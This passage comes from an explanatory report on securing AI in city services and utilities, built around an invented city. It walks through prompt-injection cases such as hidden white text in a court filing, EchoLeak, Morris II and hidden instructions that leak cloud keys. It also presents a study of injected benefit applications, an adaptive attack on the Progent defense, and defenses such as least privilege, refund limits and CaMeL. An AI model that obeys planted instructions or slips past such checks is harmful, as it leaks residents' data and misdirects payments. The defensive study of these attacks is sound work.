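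Under the fourth principle, oversight and fail-safe operation, the utility lists every AI component and records its inputs and outputs. The logs should distinguish the AI's actions from those of people and other machines. Staff need a way to bypass the AI, and the emergency plan should explain when to use it. CISA also suggests regular attack exercises and simulations, which a town with four operators may be unable to run. Such a town could reasonably start with measures that take little staff time to maintain, such as limits in the controller and one-way data links.

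The guidance is especially firm about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can invent plausible but false information. A language model could still summarize maintenance records. But if an operator asks it whether a valve is safe to open and acts on the answer, the model has in effect made a safety decision.

A plant with a one-way data link sends its readings to separate storage, where the AI reads them. An attacker who takes over the AI has no standing connection to the pumps. The AI can't change settings either, so a person has to act on its advice, which could arrive, for example, as a notification on an operator's phone. Software that adjusts a dose every five minutes needs a path to the controller, so it would have to run inside the plant's own network, and the utility would need a controlled way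 to install updates.

CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. But Wastewater Digest argues that models trained on decades of readings preserve what retiring operators know and help new hires learn. Both could happen at once, because a new operator might get good advice from the first day and never learn to work out a chemical dose alone. Running one shift a month without the AI would maintain manual skills and show which operators need more practice.

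### Three barriers around a chlorine dose

Suppose the invented city's drinking-water plant adds an AI that recommends a chlorine dose every hour, which an operator accepts or declines. Some of the chlorine reacts with material in the water, and the rest, called the residual, protects the water in the pipes. On a normal day the water uses up 1.0 milligram per liter (mg/L) of chlorine, so a dose of 2.0 mg/L leaves a residual of 1.0 mg/L. The plant wants to keep the residual between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L. These figures are invented, and a real plant would take its limits from its regulator and engineers.

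The plant has three barriers against a wrong dose:

- **Hard limits:** The controller accepts only doses from 1.5 to 3.0 mg/L, even if an operator has approved the request. Engineers can change these limits only at the controller itself, so a fault in the AI can't move them.
- **Disagreement alarm:** The AI forecasts the residual that each dose will leave. An alarm sounds if the sensor differs from the forecast by more than 0.3 mg/L for 15 minutes.
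- **Manual mode:** A switch disconnects the AI. The operator then sets the dose from a chart and checks the residual with a hand test.

If the AI misplaces a decimal point and recommends 20 mg/L, and a tired operator accepts it, the controller limits the dose to 3.0 mg/L. On a normal day, this leaves a residual of 2.0 mg/L, which is still acceptable.

The limits don't help when a storm washes more material into the water and 1.6 mg/L of the dose gets used up. If the AI still calculates with 1.0, it might recommend a dose of 1.8 and forecast a residual of 0.8. That dose is within the limits, but the real residual is only 0.2. The alarm sounds, and the operator switches to manual mode and raises the dose to 2.6, which restores the residual to 1.0.

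A slow sensor failure can get past all three barriers. Suppose a sensor drifts over several weeks until it reads 0.6 mg/L too high, while the AI keeps updating its estimates from that sensor. One day the water uses up 1.2 mg/L but appears to use only 0.6. The AI recommends a dose of 1.6 and forecasts a residual of 1.0, and the sensor reads 1.0. The real residual is 0.4, which is below the minimum. The hand test in manual mode would reveal the error, but operators have no reason to switch to that mode when the reading matches the forecast.

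| Failure | Hard limits | Alarm | Manual mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends 20 mg/L | Cap the dose at 3.0 | Sounds | Lets the operator correct the dose |
| Storm water needs more chlorine | No effect | Sounds | Lets the operator raise the dose |
| AI stops working | No effect | Has no forecast to compare | Keeps treatment going |
| Chlorine pump jams | No effect | Sounds | Doesn't help without a spare pump |
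| Sensor drifts slowly | No effect | Silent | Nobody has a reason to use it |
| Water contains something chlorine can't remove | No effect | Silent | Doesn't help |
| Attacker alters both the limits and the readings | Fail | Silent | Nobody has a reason to use it |

Regular manual tests would catch the drifting sensor because they don't rely on it. They might also expose false readings on the screen if the attacker can't alter the test kit.

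Tight limits also have a drawback. If a flood raised the water's chlorine demand to 2.8 mg/L, the highest permitted dose would leave a residual of only 0.2 mg/L. The plant needs a procedure for exceeding the limit in such an emergency, perhaps with two people present.

### How failures could spread between systems

The chlorine barriers protect one plant. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an August survey of 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, describe four ways that a failure could spread further:

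- AI adds software links to the physical ones that already connect systems. For example, a manipulated forecast of electricity demand could disturb the equipment that protects power lines.
- A failure that would have taken hours to spread, leaving operators time to respond, could spread at the speed of software.
- Several utilities may use the same model, so one compromised update could reach them all at once. This is a common-cause failure.
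- AI that protects equipment can itself amplify a disturbance, for instance when several protective systems react to one another.

The evidence for all this is sparse, according to Thapa and colleagues. Only 23 of the 226 sources deal with spread between systems, while 157 deal with new abilities to attack or defend. In their main example, which is hypothetical, an attacker tampers with material that a power company's AI assistant searches. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching step, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. That step puts more stress on neighboring systems. Other tools may then reuse the wrong information, which delays containment and complicates recovery.

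In the events described in earlier sections, faulty updates and a break-in stopped email, dispatch computers and alert systems in many places at once, and several AI services failed on the same morning. None of these failures began with an AI making a bad decision about physical equipment. The rapid spread of failures through shared software is therefore well documented, but an AI error that spreads from a power grid to a water plant is still a projection. Such an error could become more likely as more utilities let AI change settings.

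For high-risk or irreversible actions, Thapa and colleagues recommend giving AI limited authority, keeping its actions visible and reversible, and making sure people can take over. They also want utilities to measure how long a failure lasts before someone contains it, because an accurate alarm is of little use if the response comes too late.

In the chlorine example, the response might take 45 minutes: 15 for the alarm to sound, 10 for the hand test, 5 to change the dose and 15 to confirm the change. If treated water spends four hours in a tank before it leaves the plant, the operator still has more than three hours to hold it back or add chlorine. If the sensor drifts, a hand test once per eight-hour shift could come too late to do this, while a test every three hours would leave enough time. A traffic signal has no similar delay. Bad timing affects drivers within a minute or so, so the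 signal's limits have to work without waiting for a person.

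## How attackers manipulate generative AI that is in use

City services have to accept text from strangers. Residents question the chatbot, upload pay slips and email employees, and much of that text becomes input to a language model. An attacker can use the same channels, often without breaking into any system. The table shows five kinds of attack and how they might appear in the invented city.

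| Attack | What the attacker must be able to reach | What the city might see | Services most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A chat window | One request in many wordings; failed attempts to use tools | Resident chatbot |
| Indirect prompt injection | Anything the AI reads, such as an upload or an email | A summary or payment detail that doesn't match the file | Permit intake, benefit intake, staff assistant |
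| Planted false material | A page or shared file that the AI searches | The same wrong answer to many people; an edit nobody approved | Resident chatbot, staff assistant |
| Stolen key | A copy of the secret code that lets software use the AI platform | Use at odd hours or from unfamiliar places; an unexplained bill | Every service the key opens |
| Flood of requests | Any public entry point | Slow or refused answers; a fast-rising bill | Resident chatbot, then anything that shares its limits |

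### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for almost 30 years. A permit website might take the number a visitor types and insert it into a command for the database. In an attack called SQL injection, the visitor types a piece of a command instead, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterized queries, in which the software sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as a value to look up, even if it contains part of a command.

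A language model receives the city's instructions, the resident's question and any fetched document as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with no separate place for untrusted text. It responds by predicting the next token, and its training makes it likely to follow instructions in the sequence. An instruction inside a document such as a pay slip can therefore have the same effect as one from the city. Developers can label the pay slip as untrusted, but the label is part of the same sequence, so it makes the right response more likely without guaranteeing it.

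For this reason David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Gavish (2026) similarly says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

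Blocking known attack phrases doesn't help much, because an attacker can word the same request in endless ways. If a filter stopped 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 200 wordings would have an 87% chance of getting at least one through. A public chatbot would let them try all 200 in an afternoon. But failed attempts leave evidence, and David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and failed tool calls so that staff can notice an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

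David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using access the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A city should therefore assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can use, and limit those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

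### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Direct injection would do little damage through the invented city's chatbot, which can only look things up. The attacker would mostly get strange answers in their own conversation. They might also get the chatbot to reveal its standing instructions, as a Stanford student did with Microsoft's Bing Chat. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre wrote for public bodies, warns that such a leak can help attackers find weaknesses. The instructions therefore shouldn't contain anything secret, such as a key or the amount above which a payment gets extra checks.

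Direct manipulation is more serious when the AI can act. Meta's AI support assistant could help people recover their Instagram accounts. From about April 17, 2026, until early June, attackers took over other people's accounts by asking the assistant to send reset links to email addresses the attackers controlled. Meta notified at least 20,225 affected people, according to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). The method worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication, a second login step such as a code sent to a phone.

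Press accounts describe this as tricking the chatbot, but Meta said the assistant worked as intended. It blamed a bug in separate software that should have checked whether the address belonged to the account. Either way, simply comparing two email addresses would have prevented the takeovers. The invented city's permit agent needs a similar check, so that it can send a refund only to the card used to pay the fee.

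Someone has already tried indirect injection on a US court. On July 24, 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court filed two documents containing tiny white text on a white background. In that text, he told any AI reading the documents to agree with him. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the court noticed odd white space on the pages. The court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the text had no effect on its work.

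Hidden text can reach a model because software that extracts text from a PDF collects every character, whatever its color or size. Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* points out that the opposing lawyers were also possible targets, since law firms routinely run incoming documents through AI. The man who hid text in the court filings said he was auditing the court's systems, but he added more hidden messages after the judge warned him. On August 6 the judge took away his right to file electronically, so he must file on paper at the clerk's office.

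Attackers can also put instructions in an email. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, let an attacker email instructions for Copilot to an employee, who didn't have to open the message. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, it could send private information from earlier chats to the attacker's server. The employee would have seen nothing wrong, so a city would have had to find the attack in its network records. The invented city's staff assistant is exposed to this kind of attack because it searches employees' email.

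### False material in the documents a chatbot searches

An attacker can manipulate an AI system without giving it instructions. If someone gains edit access to the invented city's page about rent assistance, they can replace the phone number with their own. The chatbot would then give residents the false number, and so would the staff assistant, which uses the same page. If 5% of the chatbot's 400 daily questions were about rent help, 20 residents a day could call a scammer. A filter that checks for commands would not flag the phone number.

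A city can make its AI easier to manipulate by letting it search public comments, event listings or other pages that anyone can contribute to, because an attacker then doesn't have to break in. The first sign may be several residents complaining about the same wrong answer. Staff can trace that answer if the system records which passages it used.

Planted instructions can also persist and spread. Help Net Security describes a demonstration called Morris II, in which a malicious email entered the database that an AI email assistant searched. The assistant then wrote new emails that contained the instructions and sensitive information. In another case, called GeminiJack, instructions in shared documents or calendar entries made a workplace search tool send company data outside the organization. Deleting one conversation wouldn't end either attack, because the instructions would remain in the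 stored emails, documents or calendar entries.

NCSC-IE calls tampering with a model's training data "data poisoning". The invented city doesn't train its model, so an attacker would normally have to reach the supplier to poison the data. A city that trains its own model on its records would also have to protect the training data.

### Stolen keys and floods of requests

Software identifies itself to an AI platform with an API key, a long secret code. Anyone with a copy can use the platform at the city's expense, and may be able to read or change whatever the key gives access to. Keys leak from program code, employees' laptops and suppliers, as happened with the gateway LiteLLM. NCSC-IE warns that organizations often lose track of how many keys and accounts they have. An attacker with a stolen key may cause no failed logins, because the platform treats the attacker's requests as coming from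 the city's own software.

Attackers can also use prompt injection to steal keys. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which an AI coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions, then sent pieces of code and data about an Amazon cloud key to an outside address that the tool's default settings allowed it to contact. A city programmer using such an assistant could expose a key unrelated to the resident services.

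An attacker can flood a service with only its public address and a program that sends questions quickly. NCSC-IE calls this weakness "unbounded consumption", because nothing limits how much computing the AI uses. Suppose each answer costs the invented city one cent and the program sends ten questions a second. The attack would cost the city $360 an hour. If it started at 11 p.m., it would use up $3,000, the city's normal monthly spending on models, by 7:20 the next morning.

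A spending cap would limit the bill, but reaching it would stop the service. If all four services share one cap, or one limit on requests per minute, an attacker could block benefit intake, the city's most critical service, by flooding the far less important chatbot with requests.

### A test with applications for municipal aid

Benefit offices take in documents from people who want money, so they are an obvious place for indirect injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots* (2026), Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano of Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain tested a similar service. They built an AI assistant that follows a partner municipality's real rules for three programs: a housing allowance for young people, a grant for small businesses and emergency social aid. The assistant summarizes each application, extracts data,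 routes the file, fills in a checklist and proposes whether the applicant is eligible. It never handled live cases, and in real use an officer would make the decision.

The attacker could do only what an applicant can do, which is write the application and its attachments. The researchers combined six goals with five places to put the malicious text: free-text boxes, form fields, the body of an attachment, hidden text or metadata, and table cells. They also used five styles, such as giving a direct order or claiming to have authority. That made 150 attacks, which they ran on four models under five conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials:

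- **No defense:** The assistant had ordinary instructions that didn't mention attacks.
- **Markers:** Software put a special marker between the applicant's words to show that they were untrusted.
- **Separation:** The prompt fenced off the applicant's text and told the model whose instructions had priority.
- **Screening:** A simple program checked the applicant's text first and removed apparent commands.
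- **Combined:** The assistant used all three defenses.

The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of attacks that achieved their goal. Each goal had 100 trials per condition. The last row shows how often the assistant got every checked field right on 200 legitimate applications per condition.

| Attacker's goal | No defense | Markers | Separation | Screening | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
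| Send the file to the wrong place | 38 | 33 | 26 | 2 | 2 |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26 | 13 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Extract internal decision rules | 17 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Falsify the summary | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Get a false eligibility proposal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All attacks | 15.8 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Legitimate applications fully correct | 80.5 | 59.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 59.0 |

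The combined defenses cut the attacks' overall success rate by about 85%, but hardly changed two of the rows. Of the 14 attacks that still succeeded, 12 falsified the summary or the checklist. A screening program can spot an order to send a file to the archive because it looks out of place in an application, but a false number looks like any other number. For example, an applicant might correctly declare a monthly income of $4,000 on the form but mention $2,400 in an attached letter. If the summary reports $2,400, the model has ignored the official field without receiving any command.

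Cisneros-González and colleagues call this a "provenance gap", because the defenses don't check where a value in the output came from. They offer it as a hypothesis, since few of these attacks succeeded and some of the apparent successes may have been accurate summaries. They suggest comparing the summary with the official form fields. The idea seems promising because ordinary software can compare two numbers, but they haven't tested it.

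The markers did more harm than they prevented. Suppose 1 in 200 of the invented city's 15,000 yearly benefit applications contained an attack. At the study's rates, about 12 of those 75 attacks would succeed without a defense, 4 with screening alone and 2 with all three defenses. But the combined defenses would add errors to about 3,200 legitimate applications a year, because the markers make the text harder for the model to read. Screening alone had no measurable downside in the experiment and would be the better choice at these rates.

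The choice of model affected how often attacks succeeded about as much as the defenses did. The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small. The attack success rates were 1.9%, 8.3%, 11.5% and 15.1%, but the paper doesn't say which rate belongs to which model. These rates are averages over all five conditions, so they were presumably higher without any defense. All four are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, and larger ones might resist attacks better.

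Attacks placed in hidden text and metadata worked only 4.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for free-text boxes and 11.5% for the body of an attachment. A city that searched only for white text would miss the more effective attacks. Hidden text may still be more dangerous than these results suggest, because the researchers gave the model each attachment as a structured record that kept hidden text separate from visible text. A real PDF reader might run the two together.

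Several other limits make the results hard to apply to a working service:

- The attacks were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts the attack to the defense, would probably succeed more often.
- The screening program was a simple one, so a better one might catch more commands. It still wouldn't catch a false number unless it compared sources.
- An AI model scored the results. On a sample of 300 items, its agreement with people was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker on the checklist attacks, at 0.52.
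- With 100 trials per cell, small differences mean little. The rise from 0% to 5% for false eligibility proposals under screening could be chance.

### What the study counts as harm

The study scores attacks from 0 to 4 by the harm that would follow if an officer acted on the manipulated output. A failed attack scores 0, a procedural error 1, a loss of money or trust 2, and wrongly granting or denying aid 3. False payment details and leaked internal rules score 4.

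Successful misrouting attacks averaged 1.0 on the harm scale, false eligibility proposals 3.0, and payment fraud and rule leaks both 4.0. Cisneros-González and colleagues conclude that the most successful attack isn't the most harmful, so a city should look at both measures. The advice is sensible, but the result comes partly from the scale, which gives every successful payment or leak attack a 4.

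Some of these scores are also debatable. A city that already publishes its eligibility rules would lose little if the AI revealed them. Misrouting gets a low score, but a family could miss a rent payment if its application for emergency aid goes to the archive. Applicants have little reason to misroute their own applications, though someone who can add a document to another person's file might have one. Protecting payment details first still makes sense for the invented city, because benefit intake prepares payments.

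No officers took part in the experiment, so it doesn't measure how many manipulated outputs they would miss. People sometimes accept a computer's suggestion without checking it, especially when checking is difficult. But Cisneros-González and colleagues note that experiments in public agencies don't show officials deferring to software in every case. A caseworker may well notice the wrong income if they have 30 minutes for a file, but may read only the summary if they have five.

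### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a March white paper for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, calls prompt injection attacks "likely an increasing threat". It bases this on how widely governments use generative AI, how vulnerable the models are and how interested attackers seem to be. In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial technology chiefs, 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. These figures measure exposure and don't count attacks.

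In April the Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) went further and called the risk "real and immediate". The examples that Help Net Security takes from the CIS white paper don't fully support that claim for local governments, because none involves a city or county and most are demonstrations that an attack can work. One exception is a July 2025 update to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, that contained instructions to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later.

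The assessment by Ireland's NCSC-IE also mixes invented scenarios with real cases. In one invented scenario, a criminal takes over a tax agency's AI agents and issues fraudulent refunds. In another, spies falsify water quality readings. The real cases, such as EchoLeak and Bing Chat, involve companies' products. They show that the methods can work on software similar to what governments buy, but not how often anyone uses them against a public body.

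Google looked for prompt injection attempts on the open web by searching monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages for known injection phrases. Gemini sorted the results, and researchers then checked them by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection. Many of the rest were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions for AI tools to stay away. A small number were meant to steal data and others to delete files, but most of these seemed to be experiments with little chance of success.

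The malicious group of pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the group could have been small to begin with. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses new ones. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security company Forcepoint reported further real-world evidence the same week. The invented city's staff assistant would encounter such pages only if it could browse the web. The resident chatbot wouldn't encounter them as long as it searches only the city's own site.

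There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which prompt injection harmed a local government. The Connecticut filing was a real attempt on a public body, but it didn't affect the court's work. The Instagram takeovers did cause harm, but the victims were a company's users, and the weakness was a missing check in ordinary software. Local governments have suffered confirmed harm from older methods, such as the ransomware used against the CodeRED alert service.

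The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because few organizations are looking for them. NCSC-IE found that few of the Irish public bodies it surveyed monitored their AI specifically, although only 12 of the 77 people it contacted responded. A successful attack can also look like an ordinary mistake. In the Spanish experiment, about one in five legitimate applications had an error even with no attack and no defense in place, so a caseworker who found a falsified summary might correct it without suspecting an attack.

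## Securing the interfaces and limiting what the AI can do

If someone manipulates the fictional city's permit agent into making a request it shouldn't, the request still has to get through the city's API. The city controls which requests the API accepts, and the API doesn't process chat messages or uploaded documents as instructions.

### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a resident withdraws an application for a fence permit and asks the permit agent to refund the $120 fee. The model writes a request with the application number and the amount. The city's payment API could handle it like this:

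1. The API confirms who is asking. The request carries a token, a short message signed by the city's login system, which names the resident, the permit software and the time the token expires.
2. It looks up the application in the permit database and confirms that this resident filed it and has withdrawn it.
3. It checks each value. The application number must have the right format, and the amount can't exceed the fee paid minus any earlier refund. The API also rejects a request that contains a field it doesn't expect.
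4. It counts the refunds made in the past hour and refuses any above a set limit.
5. It records the time, the resident, the request, the decision and the reason in a log that the agent can't edit, even if it refuses the request. The log leaves out card numbers, since they would make it worth stealing.

The model should supply as little of the information in a request as possible. If it wrote the resident's name, an attacker could cause it to write someone else's, so the software takes the name from the login. The request also has no field for a card, so the model cannot specify one. The payment system looks up the card that paid the fee.

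If the agent's access depends on the resident's login, an attacker who hijacks the conversation can reach only what the resident could already see and do on the permit website. This is an example of least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. A simpler design would give the agent its own account with access to every application and tell the model to help only the person in the conversation, but prompt injection can override that instruction.

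### Keys that expire, and access that only reads

An ordinary API key works until someone cancels it, so a thief could use a leaked key for 30 days if nobody noticed the leak for that long. A token that expires after 15 minutes limits how long a thief can use it. If the token also names one application, the thief can do no more than issue one refund to the card that paid.

Short token lifetimes don't remove the risk, because the permit software still needs a lasting credential to prove its identity to the login system, and anyone who steals it can request new tokens. The city should keep this credential where none of the model's tools can read it, and accept it only from the city's own servers. Some suppliers may offer only long-lived keys, which the city can at least replace on a schedule.

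The city can also separate read access from write access. The resident chatbot needs to read only public web pages. Permit intake could have one credential for reading applications and another for creating records and requesting refunds. Benefit intake could read uploads and prepare payments but have no credential for releasing them. Someone who stole a read credential couldn't move money but could still do harm with the pay slips in benefit files.

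### The missing check at Meta

The Instagram takeovers through Meta's AI support assistant were a failure of permissions, because a bug let software send password reset links to email addresses that didn't belong to the account. Meta discovered the problem on May 31, 44 days after the breach date listed in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company disabled the assistant on May 31, canceled the outstanding links and locked the affected accounts until their owners proved who they were.

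On the weekend of the discovery, attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force, according to Krebs on Security (2026). SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* also lists the cosmetics chain Sephora as a victim.

Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that people had been discussing the weakness on Telegram since March, so the warning signs may have been public for months. Meta's figures may somewhat overstate the damage. The company calls its count of 37 victims in Nebraska an upper bound because some of the logins may have been genuine, and the same presumably applies to its overall total.

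Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection and blames Meta for letting a support bot hand over an account in one step. The criticism is fair, because the attackers asked for something the assistant was able to do. A model trained to resist hidden instructions might well have passed the request along too. Meta plans to have ordinary software check the email address before any reset begins.

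Account recovery is hard for a city too, because permissions depend on a login and the resident has lost theirs. Suppose someone asks the invented city's benefit service to send rent help to a new bank account, and says they no longer have their old phone or email address. The AI has no reliable way to confirm who they are. The service could notify every contact on file and hold the change until a caseworker has spoken to the resident. This would delay some honest people, so the city needs enough caseworkers to make those calls quickly.

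### A limit on refunds, and what it misses

Limits are useful because any of the other checks can have a bug, as Meta's did. Suppose the invented city's payment API refunds only to the original card, at most $200 each and at most 20 times an hour. Whatever anyone persuades the model to request, refunds can't cost the city more than

20 × $200 = $4,000

an hour. This figure doesn't depend on which model the city uses or how well it resists attacks, so it still holds after a model update.

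The hourly limit of 20 refunds works only if the API counts them correctly. If the counter resets at the start of each hour, the agent could make 20 refunds of $200 at 9:59 and 20 more at 10:00, for a total of $8,000 in about a minute. Counting the refunds in the past 60 minutes prevents this. The API also has to check the count and increase it in a single step. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it could read a count of 19 for both and approve both. The API needs a limit per application too, because without one, three $200 refunds could return a $600 fee without anyone approving it.

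An hourly limit can still allow a large loss over a weekend. The 63 hours between 5 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday are enough for $252,000 in refunds. If the city normally makes three refunds a day, it could also limit them to 10 in any 24 hours, which would reduce the weekend's maximum loss to $6,000. On an unusually busy day, any refunds after the tenth would wait for an employee.

Restricting refunds to the original card also removes most of the motive for an attack, because the money goes back to whoever paid it. An attacker who has paid a fee might still get a permit for free by getting it refunded.

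But the $4,000 limit covers only refunds. If the same agent could read all of a year's 10,000 permit applications, an attacker might get it to reveal names, phone numbers and floor plans in the chat without triggering a refund. The city couldn't undo that disclosure, whereas it can at least ask for refunded money back.

Tying the permit agent's access to the resident prevents most such leaks. The staff assistant is harder to protect because it works for employees who may legitimately read thousands of files. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system can send email, an injected instruction can make it send out sensitive data in a plausible message. The city could restrict the assistant to emailing internal addresses and limit how many files it opens per task, though a single leaked file may do serious harm.

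The limit also does not apply to what the agent tells people. A manipulated agent could tell a contractor that the city has approved a permit, and the contractor might start building. It could also refuse refunds that the city owes. An attacker might use up the limit by triggering 20 small refunds, so that nobody else could get one for an hour. A separate limit per resident would make this harder.

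### What a person should approve

The city can undo some actions more easily than others, which is a reasonable basis for deciding when a person has to approve them. The invented city might use these rules:

| Action | Can the city undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Save a draft or open a case | Yes | Automatic |
| Refund up to $200 | Sometimes | Automatic, within the limits |
| Refund more than $200 | Sometimes | An employee approves it |
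| Pay a resident's rent | Rarely | A caseworker approves it |
| Change the bank account for payments | Not after money has gone out | A caseworker speaks to the resident first |
| Send a resident's file outside the city | No | The AI has no tool for this |

How well human approval protects an AI agent depends on exactly what the person approves. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyzes an agent that reads incoming email and asks its user to approve each reply. In one version, approval unlocks the "send" tool once, whatever the message contains. An instruction hidden in the email can take effect after the user approves the reply but before the agent sends it. The agent then uses the approval to send private data to the attacker, and the real reply never goes out. In the other version, the user approves the exact message, and the software blocks anything else.

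Dongol compares each version with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. An agent counts as secure if an attacker can't learn more from it than from the reference agent. Machine-checked proofs show that approving the tool fails this test, while approving the exact message passes if the attacker sees only the contents and order of messages. An attacker who can also time the messages precisely might learn whether the private data matches the approved reply, which is a much smaller leak.

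The proofs cover leaked information, not wrongful payments, but a similar check would work for payments. If a caseworker approves $640 to a particular landlord's account, the payment system can refuse any request with a different amount or account.

Requiring too many approvals makes each one less useful. If benefit intake made eight tool calls per application and caseworkers had to approve every call, its 60 daily applications would produce 480 approvals. Caseworkers would probably start approving calls without reading them. If they had to approve only payments, there would be at most 60 approvals a day. The approval screen should show the amount and account from the official form, because the AI's summary may be false.

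For some tasks, software can take tools away from an AI agent instead of asking for approval. Dongol proves that hidden instructions can't leak additional information through the messages an attacker sees if the software removes every tool an injection could use before the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores those tools. Removing them later leaves a gap in which an attack can succeed. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the agent follows a plan fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every step as it goes.

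In the invented city, the staff assistant could lose its email and web tools just before it opens a message from outside. The employee would then have to start a new task to send a reply. Dongol's definition of security doesn't account for this inconvenience, and even an agent that could do nothing would meet the definition. A city therefore has to test separately whether the work still gets done.

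### Progent: rules for every tool call

Writing checks into each API is practical for a few actions, but an AI assistant for staff may have dozens of tools and do different work for each employee. Researchers have built more general systems that apply fixed rules to whatever the model requests. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its inputs, such as allowing a chat message only if the recipient is Alice. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules, applying prohibitions first and blocking any call that no rule allows. After a blocked call, the agent gets an error message and can continue with the rest of its task.

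The right rules depend on the task, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request before the model reads anything untrusted. The model can propose changes later, but an attacker's text may have influenced it by then. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that works out logically whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones didn't. Changes that permit no new calls take effect automatically, and all others need approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance.

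Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks that include planted attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every new permission to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules in AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval.

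Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as text on a product page that leads a shopping agent to favor one seller. It also doesn't check the text that an agent writes to its user.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

A permitted call can also contain a false value, as when attackers in the Spanish experiment inserted false payment details. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, addresses this by recording where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its design. If the invented city's caseworker asked such a system to prepare a rent payment, it would work roughly as follows:

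1. A planning model reads only the caseworker's request. It writes a short program that opens the application, finds the amount and account, and prepares the payment.
2. A quarantined model reads the application and extracts the two values. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the file can at most make it return a wrong value.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may see it.
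4. Before each tool call, a rule checks the tags. The city could require that the account number come from the official form, and never from an attached letter.

An attacker can therefore change a value but not the plan. This would help close the "provenance gap" that Cisneros-González and colleagues found, at least for payment details. CaMeL wouldn't stop a false summary, because it doesn't try to prevent attacks that only change text. The tags can also be wrong from the start. If a caseworker pastes part of an applicant's email into the request, CaMeL treats that text as trusted.

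Because CaMeL checks each call just before it happens, a long task may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it starts. For example, the city could require an approval step before any payment. If a plan lacks one, the software reports the problem to the planning model, which tries again. This avoids wasted work, but the check simplifies loops and may reject some safe plans.

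### Tests with attackers who adapt

Most published results for such systems come from static tests, in which researchers choose the attacks in advance. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn against relying on these tests. Filters and specially trained models also did well on static tests, but when researchers adapted their attacks to twelve of these defenses, they broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

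In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model that served as the agent and also wrote Progent's rules. They used the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo groups and ran the whole test three times. They used the standard attack and also wrote an adaptive one that presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorized, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it.

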